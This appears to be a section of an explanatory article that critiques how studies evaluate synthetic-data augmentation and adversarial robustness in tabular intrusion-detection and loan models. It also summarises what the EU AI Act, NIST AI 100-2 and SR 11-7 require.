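*Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, a July 2026 study, shows how a test can make augmentation look far more protective than it may be. The study used a boundary-seeking GAN (BGAN) to add rows for three rare classes: botnet traffic, web attacks and infiltration. TabTransformer's macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all eight classes, rose from 82.96% to 86.50%. As an earlier section described, the models also no longer lost all their performance under "attack".

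Nearly all of the gain on clean data comes from web attacks, where F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.61. For infiltration, F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The test set contains only seven infiltration rows. Judging from the scores, both versions caught six of them, and false alarms rose from one to three.

The study also didn't include a TabTransformer trained with class weights. The random forest used class weights, and its macro-F1 was 96.08% without synthetic rows and 96.14% with them. Class weights alone might have given TabTransformer much of its gain.

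The robustness test has a more serious flaw. The researchers replaced real botnet connections with new rows from the generator instead of slightly changing the real ones. The new rows may not look much like botnet traffic. The reported distance between real and generated botnet rows is 0.92, which seems to be in standard deviations, averaged over columns. A model that has seen only real traffic may be right not to recognise such rows.

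There is little reason to expect the "boundary-seeking" rows to be hard to classify. The boundary in the name separates real rows from generated ones, and the researchers trained a separate GAN on each rare class. The botnet GAN's training data contained no benign connections, so it could not learn where botnet traffic starts to look benign. For the augmented TabTransformer, the attack rows were easier to classify than real ones. Its F1 for botnets was 0.59 on real traffic, and the published change implies about 0.74 on the generated rows.

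One variant of the experiment comes close to proving that the test measures familiarity with the generator. It used BGAN rows for botnets and web attacks, but copies of real rows with a little random noise for infiltration. The model did well against generated botnets and web attacks but still lost 100% on generated infiltration rows.

The fully augmented model recognised those generated infiltration rows, although the study rates them as bad. With only 29 real examples to learn from, the generator produced rows at a distance of 8.6 from the real ones. Because no real intrusion looks like these rows, labelling them "infiltration" does not show that the model is robust.

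Another result in the same study, however, suggests that the synthetic rows made at least one model less stable. When the researchers added small random noise to benign connections that the decision tree had classified correctly, the tree flagged 11% of them without augmentation and 49% with it, at the highest noise level. These were false alarms rather than missed attacks, and TabTransformer's rate hardly changed (from 2.4% to 2.9%).

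The study recommends that future work use an independent generator or a standard attack such as PGD. An independent generator would remove the familiarity problem but would still not produce altered versions of real connections. A constrained attack on the real test rows would address both problems.

### When the rows look fine and the model doesn't work

Checking the synthetic rows can't replace testing the model. Simonetto and colleagues found nothing unusual when they compared WGAN's rows with those from CTGAN and TableGAN, two generators they considered healthy, yet TabNet approved every loan after training with the WGAN rows.

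They ran three statistical tests on five loan columns and the label for each pair of generators. Of the 54 results, 53 were significant at the 1% level, including nearly all those between the two healthy generators. The published statistics imply about half a million rows per generator, and at that size a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a gap of only 0.003 between two distributions, so a significant result means little. The tests therefore confirmed that the three generators differ but gave no reason to suspect WGAN.

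Simonetto and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell WGAN's rows from TableGAN's, and it was right half the time, no better than guessing. An out-of-distribution detector, which scores how unusual a row looks, could not separate them either. They concluded that the two sets are indistinguishable, but their own tests contradict this. For every pair of generators, at least one loan column has a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.09 or more. A simple cut-off on a column with statistic $D$ identifies the generator with an accuracy of $(1+D)/2$, or about 55% when $D$ is 0.09, so the classifier missed a difference that is detectable from a single column.

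The comparison was unlikely to find the cause anyway, because TabNet also failed with rows from the healthy generators. It caught 4% of the bad loans with CTGAN rows (MCC 0.031) and under 2% with TableGAN rows (MCC 0.015). A team that accepted the WGAN rows because they looked normal could have trained a model that approves every applicant. Checking the model's MCC would have revealed the problem immediately.

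The rows are still worth checking for broken constraints, copies of real rows and changed class proportions, all of which are easier to fix before training.

### What do official texts require?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring tests of this kind, but it doesn't apply yet. It will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, which covers evasion attacks. The article doesn't set a minimum score, specify which attacks to test, or mention synthetic training data.

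*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on EUR-Lex, postponed the application of Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The date was postponed partly because the technical standards are late, so developers also lack an agreed way to show that they comply.

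The loan model is the clearest case among the benchmark's examples because credit assessment is one of the Annex III uses whose deadline moved, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and an ordinary phishing filter is unlikely to count as high-risk. An intensive-care model could fall under the later date if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment.

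Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, a system on the market before the deadline comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining with synthetic rows is a significant change. The regulation also allows some products to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

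The regulation does mention synthetic data, but as a way to protect privacy. Developers may use sensitive personal data to look for bias only if they can't do so effectively with other data, including synthetic data. This provision doesn't address whether training on synthetic data could weaken a model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks and defences. Its 2025 edition is voluntary and sets no pass mark. It separates evasion from poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. A company that buys synthetic rows from a supplier should consider both. The taxonomy lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against evasion, while Simonetto and colleagues call defences based on adversarial training the only reliable ones. Neither list includes ordinary augmentation,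 so a team has no general reason to assume that it protects a model.

For US banks, the best-known text on model risk is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. Baviskar cites it as one of the frameworks that increasingly favour early warnings of adversarial weakness. That is a generous reading, because the guidance predates most research on attacks against neural networks. SR 11-7 calls more generally for independent validation, ongoing monitoring and a comparison of predictions with outcomes. It also calls for banks to identify, justify and document any proxy data they use to build a model, which could reasonably include synthetic borrowers. Because the text is old, a bank should check with its supervisor which guidance now applies.
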